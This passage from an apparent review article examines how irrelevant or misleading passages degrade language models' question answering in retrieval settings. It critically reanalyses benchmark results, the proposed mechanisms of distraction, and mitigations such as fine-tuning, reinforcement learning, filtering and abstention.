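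| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.0 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.0 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 72.4 |

Five models of very different ability ended within seven points of one another, while the other two lost less than seven points each. Since those two did not fail, the distractors cannot have made most of the questions unanswerable. The researchers also ran both of them through the same outside hosting service, but ran the other five through Google's service or on their own machines.

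A second set of results in *Lost in the Noise* gives more reason to suspect the set-up. Before training three of the models, the researchers reported those models' untrained scores again. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 28.0 on MultihopRAG with hard negatives in the main results, but 61.0 in the second set. Its Musique score went from 22.2 to 46.5. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the questions and passages were the same both times, invalid distractors cannot explain it, and something else about the runs must have changed, such as the prompt or the length allowed for an answer.

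Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51-point drop may therefore combine real distraction, trust in false statements and a fault in the set-up, in unknown proportions. Anyone with the data could separate these causes by applying the sufficient-context test to a hundred of the passages and rerunning all seven models through the same service. Until then, the drop is weak evidence of how easily a strong model is distracted.

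### BBQ and the random documents

The researchers also conclude that harmless random text can make models misaligned. They cite BBQ scores, which fell from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, but their table lists these lower scores under hard negatives. The two models scored 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents, and 84.0 and 85.0 with random chats. Results from smaller models support the claim better. With random documents, Qwen3-4B fell from 82.0 to 54.0 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 73.0 to 52.6.

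The hard negatives are doubtful evidence here as well. In the printed BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. One question describes two parents, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar, who refused to sign a permission slip, and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The printed example omits the distractor, but the model's reasoning refers to its contents. In one story, Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view, while Miguel makes decisions jointly with his wife. The model answered "Noor". The stories don't establish that she strictly obeys her husband, but they gave the model evidence that the original question lacked.

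When the correct answer is "not enough information", any added story about the same two people can supply the missing information and make that answer wrong. Another printed distractor begins a detailed account of a theft, although the question asks which of two people was not involved in it. The instructions may have made this problem worse. In the same example without a distractor, the model's reasoning refers to being told that each document argues for one of the options, which gives the model a reason to look for the option a document favours.

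### Company facts

Havaldar and Santus tested a simpler distractor on somewhat newer models. Their passage is the opening of another company's Wikipedia article, averaging 60 to 158 words depending on the stock market index. It is usually true and clearly names its subject. For each of four kinds of fact, they grouped the indices by how accurately a model answered without a passage, then measured the distraction rate within each group. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the groups.

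| Fact | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | 0–2% | 64–80% | 33–79% |
| Industry | 0–4% | 14–35% | 14–40% |
| Key people | 1–20% | 44–75% | 10–42% |
| Headquarters | 0–6% | 27–69% | 4–29% |

GPT-5's 20% rate comes from a small group and has a standard error of 13 points. Its other rates are all 6% or lower. Claude Sonnet 4 lost far more of its correct answers. Its lower starting accuracy on some topics does not explain the gap, which also appears where the two models started with similar accuracy. On industry questions, both models started at 80% to 84%, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 19% to 29% of its correct answers while GPT-5 lost up to 3%. On headquarters questions, both started at about 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 35% while GPT-5 lost none.

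Claude Sonnet 4's founding-year result is hard to explain. The model may have copied the other company's founding year, which was one of the four options, but most of the distracting paragraphs may not have included that year. Havaldar and Santus found that 61% of the companies' own opening paragraphs left out the founding year, and the distracting paragraphs may have been similar. The losses are close to the 75% expected from guessing. Perhaps the passage led the model to stop using its memory, much as unrelated paragraphs led other models to say they were unsure, though this test did not offer that answer. The published settings also do not show whether Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before answering, as GPT-5 does by default.

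Half the questions run in the opposite direction, giving a fact such as a headquarters city and asking which company it matches. In these questions, the added paragraph describes one of the wrong options, and if it gives that company's headquarters, it helps the model rule the option out. Separate distraction rates for the two directions would show whether this matters.

Accuracy without a passage predicted the distraction rate for only some models. For LLaMA-70B on founding years, the rate fell from 79% in the group with the lowest accuracy to 33% in the group with the highest, and GPT-5 nano's fell from 31% to zero. LLaMA-8B's rate did not decline in this way. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the pattern where it appears.

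Havaldar and Santus also tested false statements by taking the same paragraphs and replacing the other company's name with that of the company in the question, so that Apple became a pharmaceutical firm in New Jersey. GPT-5 often accepted these false versions, losing 27% to 68% of its correct answers, depending on the fact and the group. The original paragraphs, which were true but about the wrong company, had hardly affected its answers. Wang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in smaller models, though true statements also misled those models fairly often.

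The GPT-5 figures warrant caution because the model scored lower than the smaller GPT-5 mini. In their comparison of the two question directions, Havaldar and Santus report an accuracy of 73% to 78% for GPT-5 and 89% for GPT-5 mini. They checked for a fault in how they had read the answers and found none.

### The models of 2026

As of early December 2026, no published distractor test of question answering appears to cover the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families, or the strongest recent open-weight models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help word their passages, and used both it and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the questions, but the six models they tested were older open ones with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Kukreja and colleagues, writing in November 2026, studied five models of similar size or smaller, including GPT-2 XL from 2019, the oldest of the five. Open models of this size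 are cheap to run, and researchers can inspect their internal workings, but they are a poor guide to how the systems most people use would perform.

The nearest evidence comes from tests of other abilities. *QMFOL* (2026) generates logic problems and adds 5 to 20 rules that are not needed to solve them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 lost less accuracy than the other models tested. Based on a follow-up experiment with Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, the paper attributes most of that model's loss to the content of the rules and little to the added length. Unlike a misleading passage, though, an unneeded rule does not come from a source that the model might trust.

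*VoiceLongMemEval* (2026) tests whether assistants remember how a user sounded. The researchers varied the number of distractors and gave the models descriptions of the voice:

| Model | 3 distractors | 5 distractors | 10 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.4% | 56.4% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.1% | 47.5% | 44.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8's apparently steady decline amounts to 14 fewer correct answers out of 202 questions, and each figure comes from a single run. The researchers do not infer a trend from it. The test had no condition without distractors, so the figures don't measure how much the first three lowered accuracy.

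*SealQA* is closer to ordinary question answering, since it pairs hard factual questions with noisy search results. GPT-5 with search tools scored at most 43.2% on SEAL-0, one part of the benchmark. The questions are therefore difficult for a search system as a whole, but measuring how many answers the noise changed would take a second run with the misleading results removed.

The only new model with a direct result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the test. The model saw four worked examples and then a factual question, either with no documents or with documents for each example and for the final question. The documents for the examples supported their answers, but those for the final question did not contain the answer. Before the developers added training against this problem, scores were 30% to 40%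 lower with documents than without them.

The design probably exaggerates the loss. The four worked examples lead the model to look for the answer in the documents, but the fifth set of documents is irrelevant. Using worked examples with irrelevant documents, or a mixture of relevant and irrelevant ones, would show how much of the loss comes from this effect. But a RAG system whose search usually works has a similar effect, so the condition is plausible.

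These results don't settle how the newest models would do. GPT-5's low rates on company facts make it plausible that they ignore a true paragraph about the wrong subject. They may do worse on harder material, such as the hedged passages of Amiraz and colleagues or the false reasoning chains of Bhuiya and colleagues, which misled the strongest models in those studies. Wu and colleagues' passages are public and easy to reuse, but they have been online since 2024 and may be in the newer models' training data, so freshly generated passages would be a better test.

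### Comparing results across studies

The percentages in these studies measure different things, and the conditions behind them differ too.

| Study | Usual added text | Could the model decline to answer? | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One passage | Yes | Share of all questions given the target wrong answer |
| *Lost in the Noise* | Over 12,000 tokens | In some tasks | Relative fall in a harmonic mean |
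| Havaldar and Santus | One paragraph | No | Share of correct answers lost |
| Wang and colleagues | One statement | Yes | Share of correct answers switched to the target |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | Several documents | Not stated | Relative fall in score |

The relative fall in accuracy, (C₀ − C₁)/C₀, is a lower limit on the distraction rate, because newly correct answers can offset lost ones. If the AliceAI scores are plain accuracy, the model lost at least 30% to 40% of its correct answers, a much higher rate than GPT-5's on company facts. This comparison does not adjust for differences in how hard the tests are. The calculation also fails for an average over several datasets, or for a score that counts the best of eight attempts.

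How a test scores unsure replies can reverse its conclusion. Unrelated passages hardly distracted GPT-3.5 Turbo on PopQA as measured by the misrepresentation ratio, but its accuracy would have shown it losing most of its correct answers, because it usually replied that it was unsure.

Order can have a similar effect when a gold passage is present. Wang and colleagues found that a false statement misled models in 38.1% of cases when it came before the gold passage and in 3.9% when it came after. A study that used only one order could report either figure. Order made little difference for true statements about the wrong case.

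Papers also use labels such as "related" differently. Wu and colleagues call a passage related if it connects the subject of the question with a wrong answer, while Kukreja and colleagues use the term for a passage that states the same kind of fact about another subject. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, a sentence about the capital of France made "Berlin" a more likely answer for the capital of Germany. This does not contradict Wu and colleagues' ranking, because the sentence acts as a worked example of the task and does not connect Germany with Paris.

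Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and so is the direction of a difference that recurs in several studies. Text made to resemble the question usually misleads models more than random text does, and false statements about the right subject mislead them more than true statements about a different subject. Model rankings carry over much less well from one dataset to another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro held up better than gpt-oss-120b on one of NoisyBench's question-answering datasets and far worse on the other two.

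## Why models are distracted, and whether instructions or training help

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A distractor might raise the score of a wrong answer directly, lead the model into faulty reasoning, or take attention away from the gold passage. Researchers have some evidence for each of these, but most of it comes from single sentences and templates, and little from generated passages like the one about Erving and Baltimore.

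### Words in the prompt become more likely

Niu and colleagues found that a model raises the score of any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They put a short context before a question, such as what colour a mango is inside, and recorded the model's scores for the correct word and the word in the context. The context was a true statement of the same kind (bananas are white inside), a true statement of another kind (Canada's capital is Ottawa), a false statement (bananas are green inside) or a single random word such as "Promotion".

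The word from the context became more probable in all five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B, even when it was random. The random word's probability usually started between 0.001% and 0.1% and could grow by a factor of 10 to 100. A word that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% is still very unlikely to be the model's answer, so entrainment probably matters most for words that were already fairly probable. A well-chosen target wrong answer, such as another city when the question asks for a birthplace, is such a word.

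Meaning also has an effect. A false fact raised the score of its word more than a true fact did, and the false word ended with the higher score.

The researchers then intervened in the model itself. They worked with attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. The researchers trained an on-off switch for each head, looking for a small set whose removal would lift the correct word as far as possible above the distracting one. Depending on the relation, this set contained between 30 and 110 heads, or 2.9% to 10.7% of the total. For questions about capital cities it contained 36, with these effects on facts that the researchers had kept out of the training:

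| Average score | No context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting word, original model | 8.75 | 12.99 |
| Distracting word, 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Correct word, original model | 19.51 | 20.68 |
| Correct word, 36 heads off | 19.49 | 21.21 |

In the original model, the context moved the distracting word from an average rank of about 1,757 to about 38. With the heads turned off, the word moved only from 1,707 to 1,290.

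The researchers changed the model and saw the effect shrink, which is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But the correct capital had an average rank of 1 in all four conditions, so the experiment suppressed a rival word and did not correct wrong answers. Switching off the heads may also have done more than undo the distraction. With the heads off and a context present, the correct word led by 13.2 points, compared with 10.8 in the original model with no context.

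One example suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. The context gave Moscow as Germany's capital, and the question asked for Nigeria's. Moscow became the fourth most likely answer, but Berlin, which was nowhere in the prompt, became the second, apparently because the context mentioned Germany. Switching off the heads moved Moscow to 68th place and Berlin to 53rd.

Switching off these heads is some way from being a practical remedy. The heads differ from one relation to another, so a system would have to identify the kind of question before it knew which to switch off. Scores on spelling correction and translation fell by at most 3 points, but a RAG system also has to extract the correct answer from a gold passage, and the same heads may help it do so. Repeating the experiment with the Baltimore paragraph would show whether switching off the heads stops the model from being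 misled. Repeating it with a gold passage would show whether the model can still extract the correct answer.

### Longer reasoning and misplaced attention

*Lost in the Noise* examines models that reason before answering. The researchers sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by similarity score. Accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer from the least similar group to the most similar. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so having more text to read does not explain the increase. The researchers suggest that models spend time checking whether similar text is useful, and that the extra reasoning makes their answers worse.

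The first half of that explanation is plausible, but the second does not follow from the data. A hard question can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer. The five groups also mix random documents, random chats and hard negatives, and the most similar group is probably mostly hard negatives, some of which may contain real evidence for a wrong answer. Only some of these are generated. A better test would keep the question and distractor the same and vary the limit on the model's reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning can lower accuracy on simple problems with irrelevant details.

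The attention analysis in *Lost in the Noise* uses arithmetic problems from that work. One begins "You have a cat and a dog" and adds a sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights. Qwen3-4B paid more attention to the added sentence when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation too. The researchers acknowledge that a model may attend to a distractor in order to reject it. A model that has already gone wrong may also return to the distractor more often. Niu and colleagues changed the scores to see whether the answer changed, but *Lost in the Noise* did not do the same with attention.

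The researchers also gave models between zero and ten hard negatives and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy rose with each added hard negative, which they interpreted as growing uncertainty. However, their measure uses only the ten tokens with the highest entropy in a response. A longer response has more tokens to choose from, so the measure could rise with length alone. If the measure covers the reasoning as well as the final answer, comparing responses of equal length would be fairer.

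### Competition between similar passages

Gao and colleagues explained distraction in long prompts by the total attention that hard distractors take from the gold passage. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, consider the single strongest distractor instead. They assume that the attention score of the evidence has an upper limit, while the scores of N distractors vary at random. If any distractor scores above a certain level, the evidence gets too little attention to be of use. Let q be the chance that one distractor stays below that level. All N stay below it with probability qᴺ, so

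accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀)qᴺ

where a₀ is the highest accuracy the model can reach when the evidence gets too little attention. With q at 0.99 and a₀ at zero, accuracy can be no higher than 90% with 10 distractors, 37% with 100 and 5% with 300. To keep accuracy steady, the lead of the evidence has to grow roughly as √(2 log N). That growth is slow: from 100 to 1,000 distractors, the lead must rise from about 3.0 to 3.7 times the spread of the distractors' scores.

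The theorem assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed. Measurements in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B did not fit that assumption well, although the highest distractor score was within 7% of the prediction in five of six cases. Gemma-3-4B answered all 30 questions in this part of the study correctly, so strong competition for attention did not by itself produce errors.

Ghaffari and colleagues then tested whether the kind of distractor matters when the length is fixed. Each prompt held 300 short records (about 20,000 tokens), one of which contained the answer to a question such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The table gives accuracy for the two models with enough usable replies.

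| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
| Castles of other characters, in the same wording | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Castles of characters with the same surname, in the same wording | 100% | 98.3% |

The researchers conclude that shared wording does more harm than similar names, but the only statistically significant drop in the table is the 11 points that Claude Sonnet 4 lost in the third row. That drop comes from four errors in 36 replies. More than a third of the calls to that model had failed, and the failures may not have been random. Shared wording also cannot explain the drop by itself, because the records in the last row share the same wording and Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors on them.

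This experiment intervened on the prompt by changing the records directly. The researchers did not measure attention, so the results don't show whether attention caused the errors. The records also came from templates and were much more uniform than the passages a language model writes.

A second experiment produced a far larger effect. The prompt contained one sentence stating a secret code and 50 other sentences, k of which repeated it with a different number. Gemma-3-4B answered 15 questions at each value of k. The last row of the table, which is not part of the study, gives the accuracy expected from picking one of the stated codes at random.

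| Rival sentences (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Random choice | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The results in the two rows are close. The rival sentences give other answers to the same question, and nothing in the prompt marks the right one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. When the other sentences were true distractors, giving the code for something else, such as a backup code, accuracy stayed at 100%. Liu found similar results with the codes of rivers.

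### Instructions and worked examples

Wu and colleagues tried three simple prompt changes to reduce distraction in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each prompt contained five distractors, a gold passage and the model's own background passage. In separate runs, they told the model to think step by step, told it to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", or showed it examples of passages labelled relevant or irrelevant. The instruction to ignore irrelevant text helped slightly, but the other two changes made the model choose the target wrong answer more often.

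Their question about Åkerö Castle shows how step-by-step reasoning can go wrong. Without it, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its answer from memory, Oxenstierna. When told to reason, it noted that Wrangel had helped develop many Swedish estates and concluded that he had founded this one. It had also read that Tessin, the real founder, commissioned a new building there, but dismissed him because he came later. Reasoning let the model turn a loose connection into an argument, though the passage about Wrangel was also a strong hint toward the wrong answer.

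The labelled examples probably failed because of flaws in the examples themselves. One example has the question of where Alfred Jefferis Turner was born, and it labels a passage about London "relevant", although the visible part only describes the city's history and landmarks. A second passage, which gives his birthplace as Canton, is also labelled "relevant". A reader would learn little from these labels about what relevance means. The example also doesn't show how to use the labels to reach an answer.

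Shi and colleagues had more success when they added an irrelevant sentence to a worked arithmetic example. The example included a full solution that left that sentence unused, which showed the model how to ignore it. The distractor was also easier to ignore, because a neighbour's bus journey does not suggest a wrong number of fairground tickets the way Wrangel's interest in castles suggests a wrong founder.

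Longer and more elaborate instructions have not clearly done better. *Lost in the Noise* tested three methods that use a language model to improve the prompt or build up notes over many attempts. None made a noticeable difference, perhaps because the model doing the editing can be distracted too. The researchers also gave models tools, including a retriever and a calculator. The tools raised scores when there was no added text but lowered them with every kind of added text. The researchers think a mistaken idea taken from a distractor carries over into later steps, where the model may search for more text on the same wrong subject.

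### Training on hard distractors

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Wu and colleagues tested a version of Llama2-13B that Yoran and colleagues had fine-tuned to withstand irrelevant passages. On 100 cases, its misrepresentation ratio was 25%, compared with 61% for the ordinary model. The gap is too large to be chance, and it is encouraging that the model had not trained on this kind of generated passage. But practice at answering questions might have helped even without distractors, and the fine-tuned model might simply have said "not sure" more often. Training a version only on gold passages and counting unsure replies would test both explanations.

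In a more controlled comparison, Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages and the correct answer. They trained one version of each model on the top five search results, another on the top five after reranking, and a third on hard distractors. Half of the third version's prompts held a gold passage and the four most distracting passages available, and the other half held five distracting passages and no gold passage.

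The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.8% on Natural Questions when the prompt had no gold passage. Training on search results raised its accuracy to 21.0%, and training on hard distractors raised it to 32.0%. When the prompt included a gold passage, training on search results gave the higher accuracy, 62.4% compared with 59.8% for hard distractors. The next table gives overall accuracy by the kind of passage in the test.

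| Test | Original model | Trained on search results | Trained on reranked results | Trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search results | 48.2 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| Natural Questions, hard | 31.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 47.6 |
| PopQA, search results | 45.9 | 54.1 | 55.6 | 52.4 |
| PopQA, hard | 30.5 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA, search results | 84.2 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 83.6 |
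| TriviaQA, hard | 61.3 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 79.2 |

Of the four models, the one trained on hard distractors is the best only in the rows marked "hard". Both of the other trained versions beat it on ordinary search results. Fine-tuning the larger model on hard distractors might make a working system slightly worse, but the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained more broadly.

Whether the hard-trained model does better than the model trained on search results depends on how often the search fails to find a gold passage. On ordinary search results for Natural Questions, the hard-trained model scored 16.7% without a gold passage and 61.1% with one, while the other model scored 10.0% and 66.9%. The hard-trained model would therefore score higher overall only if more than about 46% of prompts lacked a gold passage. The averages imply that about 21% did in this test.

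The comparison also varies both how hard the distractors are and how often the gold passage is missing. Half of the hard training prompts had no gold passage, but probably only about a fifth of the prompts made from search results lacked one, if they resembled the test prompts. The correct answer was always the training target, so prompts without a gold passage trained the model to answer from memory. That training may explain much of the gain, whether or not the distractors were hard. Training another version on ordinary search results, with the gold passage missing from half the prompts, would separate the two explanations.

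### Rewarding the model for finding the evidence

*Lost in the Noise* compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer. The other also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information in a marked part of its response. A second model compared that part with the correct reference. Each training question came with distractors, helpful hints, both, or neither.

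The researchers average their results over eleven datasets using the harmonic mean, which exaggerates some of the gains. The table gives ordinary averages for the three question-answering datasets with hard negatives.

| Model | Before training | Special prompt | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
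| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning lowered the scores of all three models, and reinforcement learning raised them. The reward for evidence beat the simpler reward for the two Qwen models but not for the Llama model. Over all eleven datasets, the evidence reward added 2 to 3 points for each model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a prompt designed for searching through long documents did nearly as well as the best training on these questions, even though the researchers conclude that prompting fails.

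Two of the published gains need correcting. The largest, a 306% rise for the Llama model with hard negatives, is 58% using an ordinary average. The other, a 55.4% rise for Qwen3-4B with random documents, should be 25%, because the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.6, not the printed 55.5.

The results table for training has no condition without distractors, so part of the improvement could be a general gain in skill. However, the share of responses whose reasoning followed a distractor fell during training with the evidence reward, which is some evidence of a more specific effect. A reward for the final answer alone is the same whether the model used the evidence, guessed correctly or already knew the answer.

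Huang and colleagues used preference training, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses to the same prompt. They report that this made models significantly more robust to the distracting additions found by their search, while changing the prompt helped little. The models could answer the original questions, so Huang and colleagues conclude that distraction is a weakness in a model's ability to use what it knows.

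It is easy to overestimate how much a model has improved when the misleading additions used to test it were found by search. The search keeps wording that made one model answer incorrectly, and almost any change to that model may restore some of its correct answers. GPT-4o-mini recovered some on a second attempt without any training. A fair test of the trained model would use additions found by searching against a different model, or would run a new search against the trained one.

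### Why fine-tuning helped in one study and hurt in another

The models, training and tests all differed. Amiraz and colleagues took models that normally give short answers, trained them on more short answers, and tested them on the same kind of question. They also adjusted only a small set of added weights, which limits how much a model can change. The models in *Lost in the Noise* depend on long reasoning, and fine-tuning taught them to produce an answer and a supporting reference. If the training examples lacked that reasoning, the models may have lost some of the skill they needed for hard questions, which is consistent with the researchers' own explanation that fine-tuning caused forgetting.

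Length could also have contributed. The fine-tuning cut each example off at 8,192 tokens, while most of the added texts in the benchmark were longer than 12,000 tokens. A model could have learned to handle distractors in short prompts without learning to find evidence in long ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the model learns from its own responses, so it can keep its usual way of reasoning. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses to prompts with distractors. If the damage disappeared, the likely cause would be the form of the training examples rather than fine-tuning itself.

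### Filtering passages and declining to answer

Another approach is to remove distractors before the model reads them. In Ghaffari and colleagues' theorem, a filter that keeps K of the N distractors replaces qᴺ with qᴷ. Keeping 10 of 100 would raise the earlier limit from 37% to 90%. If the filter also lost the gold passage one time in ten, the limit would be about 81%. The researchers tested filtering with GPT-4.1 on prompts of up to 512,000 tokens, using BM25 to pick the passages. They found that filtering can help the model use the evidence, but the overall benefit depends on how often the filter keeps that evidence.

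The calculation treats all distractors as equally dangerous, so it overestimates how much a similarity-based filter helps. Such a filter discards the harmless passages first and keeps the ones that look most like an answer, as Amiraz and colleagues found with reranking. A tester should therefore count how many distractors get through, as well as how often the gold passage does. The ranking check in *Sieve and Sage* suits this purpose.

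An entailment model is a more suitable filter for linkage passages and anecdotes, which do not support any answer. Yoran and colleagues proposed using one to remove irrelevant text before it reaches the question-answering model. However, the filter may also reject gold passages that support the answer indirectly or supply only one of the two facts a question needs.

When no useful passage is left, the system can answer from memory or decline to answer, and training for one makes the other less likely. The fine-tuning prompt of Amiraz and colleagues asked for a single concise answer, and their scoring counted any refusal as wrong. A legal service might want the system to decline instead. The refusal rates in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* showed that refusal is not a complete defence. A tester has to choose the desired behaviour first, because that choice can determine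 whether a change in the model counts as progress or damage.

### Judgement of relevance or recognition of a style

A trained model may do better because it checks whether a passage answers the question, or because it has learned what the distractors look like, as Jia and Liang's retrained model apparently had. A tester can find out which by leaving some of the material out of the training and using it only in the test.

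| Left out of training | What a poor result on it would suggest |
|---|---|
| One passage type, such as common characteristics | The model learned to reject particular kinds of connection |
| All passages by one generator | It learned another generator's wording |
| Some subjects and relations | It learned facts or names from the training questions |
| Retrieved distractors | It learned to recognise generated text |

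It is best to leave out one thing at a time. If the test changes the generator, the passage type and the subjects together, any of them could explain a poor result.

Amiraz and colleagues tested on three question collections that they had not used for training, so the gains are not limited to particular questions. But their hard test passages came from the same eight methods as the training passages, and Claude wrote the generated ones in both, so the models may have learned to recognize Claude's style. The tests on ordinary search results are more informative, because the larger model still gained there when the gold passage was missing. Recognizing Claude's style cannot explain that gain, but a habit of answering from memory could.

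The data in *Lost in the Noise* allow a rough check of the same kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for training and for most of the benchmark, but those for the three question-answering datasets came from elsewhere. If the models had mainly learned Gemini's style, they should have gained less on these three. With the evidence reward, Qwen3-4B gained less on them (3.2 points, against 10.5 on the other eight), but the Llama model gained about as much (14.3 against 16.2) and Qwen3-30B-A3B gained more (4.9 against 1.5). These results show no consistent sign that the models learned Gemini's style, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

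A model could pass all of these tests by ignoring every passage, so the tester also has to check that it still uses relevant text. The clearest check is a pair of passages that differ in a single statement. For example, one passage says that an invented congressman works as a hatter in Danbury, and the other adds his birthplace. Because the man is invented, the model can't answer from memory. Asked where he was born, it should say that it doesn't know after reading the first passage and give the birthplace after reading the second. A model that copies any city it sees will answer "Danbury" after the first passage, and one that has learned to reject passages written in this style will fail to give the birthplace after the second.

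Questions about real subjects need one more condition, in which a reliable gold passage corrects the answer the model gives from memory. A model trained to fall back on its memory may resist every distractor and still repeat an outdated fact when the passage gives the correct one. The tester should run this check and the paired passages before and after training. Otherwise, if the model already ignored some gold passages, the training would look worse than it was.
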